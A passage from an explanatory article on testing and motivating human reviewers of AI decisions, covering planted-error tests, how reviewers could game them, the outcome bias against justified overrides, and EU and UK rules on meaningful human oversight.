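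Yin and colleagues show that the incentive disappears only if reviewers can recognise every planted error before making any effort. They would then check only the planted errors and still get excellent scores. The random sample of approvals guards against this. If a team catches 90% of planted errors but the second reviewers keep finding real errors among its approvals, the tests have become too easy.

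Planted errors can also be harder or easier to catch than real ones. John Pistole, who ran TSA before 2015, called the agency's own testers "super terrorists" because they knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit, Good Morning America reported. A low score on such tests is therefore weak evidence of how often screeners miss ordinary smugglers. When an employer plants errors by altering AI outputs, the errors are more likely to be too easy to catch, for example if someone just changes a digit.

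Yin and colleagues prefer to test reviewers with mistakes that the AI really made and that people later corrected. Nothing about these mistakes shows reviewers that they are test cases, but the set includes only errors that somebody has already caught. If no reviewer ever notices a certain kind of wrong drug dose, that error will never enter the test set, and a team could score 100% while missing every such dose. Employers should therefore also take test cases from successful appeals, later outcomes and specialists who check a random sample from scratch.

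A bonus for catching planted errors can tempt people to flag everything. Rejecting the AI's answer isn't enough in Yin and colleagues' labelling tasks, because the reviewer has to supply the right one. But a reviewer who only approves or rejects could reject all 1,000 cases in the earlier example, catch all 50 planted errors and collect $1,429 for no effort, while the careful reviewer would collect $1,000. If the AI errs in 2% of the other cases, a deduction of just over $1.50 for each false override would make rejecting everything unprofitable. A simpler remedy is to pay only when the reviewer says what is wrong.

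Establishing the right answer is expensive, and some cases have no agreed answer. An employer can avoid this problem by planting only clear mistakes, such as a wrong patient or a date that contradicts the file, but the test then doesn't measure judgement, which may be the best reviewers' main strength. Blind second opinions can test some of that judgement, provided the employer looks into disagreements instead of assuming the first reviewer was wrong.

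Planting errors in live work has its own risk. If a reviewer approves a planted denial of treatment, the system has to withdraw it before it reaches the patient. Employers can avoid this risk by testing reviewers on old files, as radiologists' test sets do, but TSA's screeners passed their annual tests and still missed the fake explosives.

If an employer uses the results to dismiss people, reviewers may also stop discussing their mistakes openly. Radiology departments protect this kind of discussion by keeping peer learning out of performance evaluations. An employer can reduce this risk by scoring reviewers only on planted errors, not on the real mistakes they report themselves.

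### When a justified doubt finds nothing

Even with a good scorecard, managers must decide how to judge overrides that turn out to be wrong. The best evidence on how they do this comes from financial auditing. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart asked auditors to evaluate a subordinate who had spent extra time on a suspicious figure. In every version, the suspicion was reasonable and the subordinate did the same work on the same evidence. The evaluators still gave lower ratings when the inquiry found an innocent explanation than when it found a misstatement.

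This matters a great deal where errors are rare. The careful reviewer in the thousand cases made about 34 overrides, of which about 20 were wrong. A supervisor who penalised every wrong override would penalise that reviewer about 20 times and the quick reviewer twice. Both reviewers would learn to raise doubts only when nearly sure, and would miss errors that at first look only slightly odd.

The auditors' evaluations concerned people's work, not AI output, but someone who questions an AI recommendation is in the same position. The supervisor sees the delay and usually sees that the AI was right. If reviewers record their reasons in advance, as underwriters should, the employer can judge their doubts fairly by showing a colleague a sample of these notes, without the outcomes, and asking whether a competent reviewer would have stopped to ask. A reviewer who often raises doubts that colleagues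 find unreasonable has a real problem, and a high count of false overrides should prompt someone to check for it.

### What the law asks of reviewers and employers

European law covers who may review AI decisions in more detail than how to measure their work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

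Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or forbids targets for speed or agreement. But an employer that gives reviewers two minutes for a check that takes ten would struggle to argue that it had given them the necessary support. An employer that disciplines them for overriding the system may have taken away their authority in practice.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (they must not be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. The Act deals fairly directly with power and knowledge but leaves motivation, which pay and performance targets affect most, largely to the employer.

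British rules come closer to testing whether the review has any effect. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, and significant decisions of this kind require extra safeguards. In its guidance on AI and data protection, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation and must weigh it against other information. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

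A 99.6% agreement rate could therefore count against an employer that has no other evidence of what its reviewers do. An employer could get such evidence from the "mystery shopping" exercises recommended in the ICO's audit guidance, in which the organisation feeds in deliberately misleading data and checks whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI's decision.
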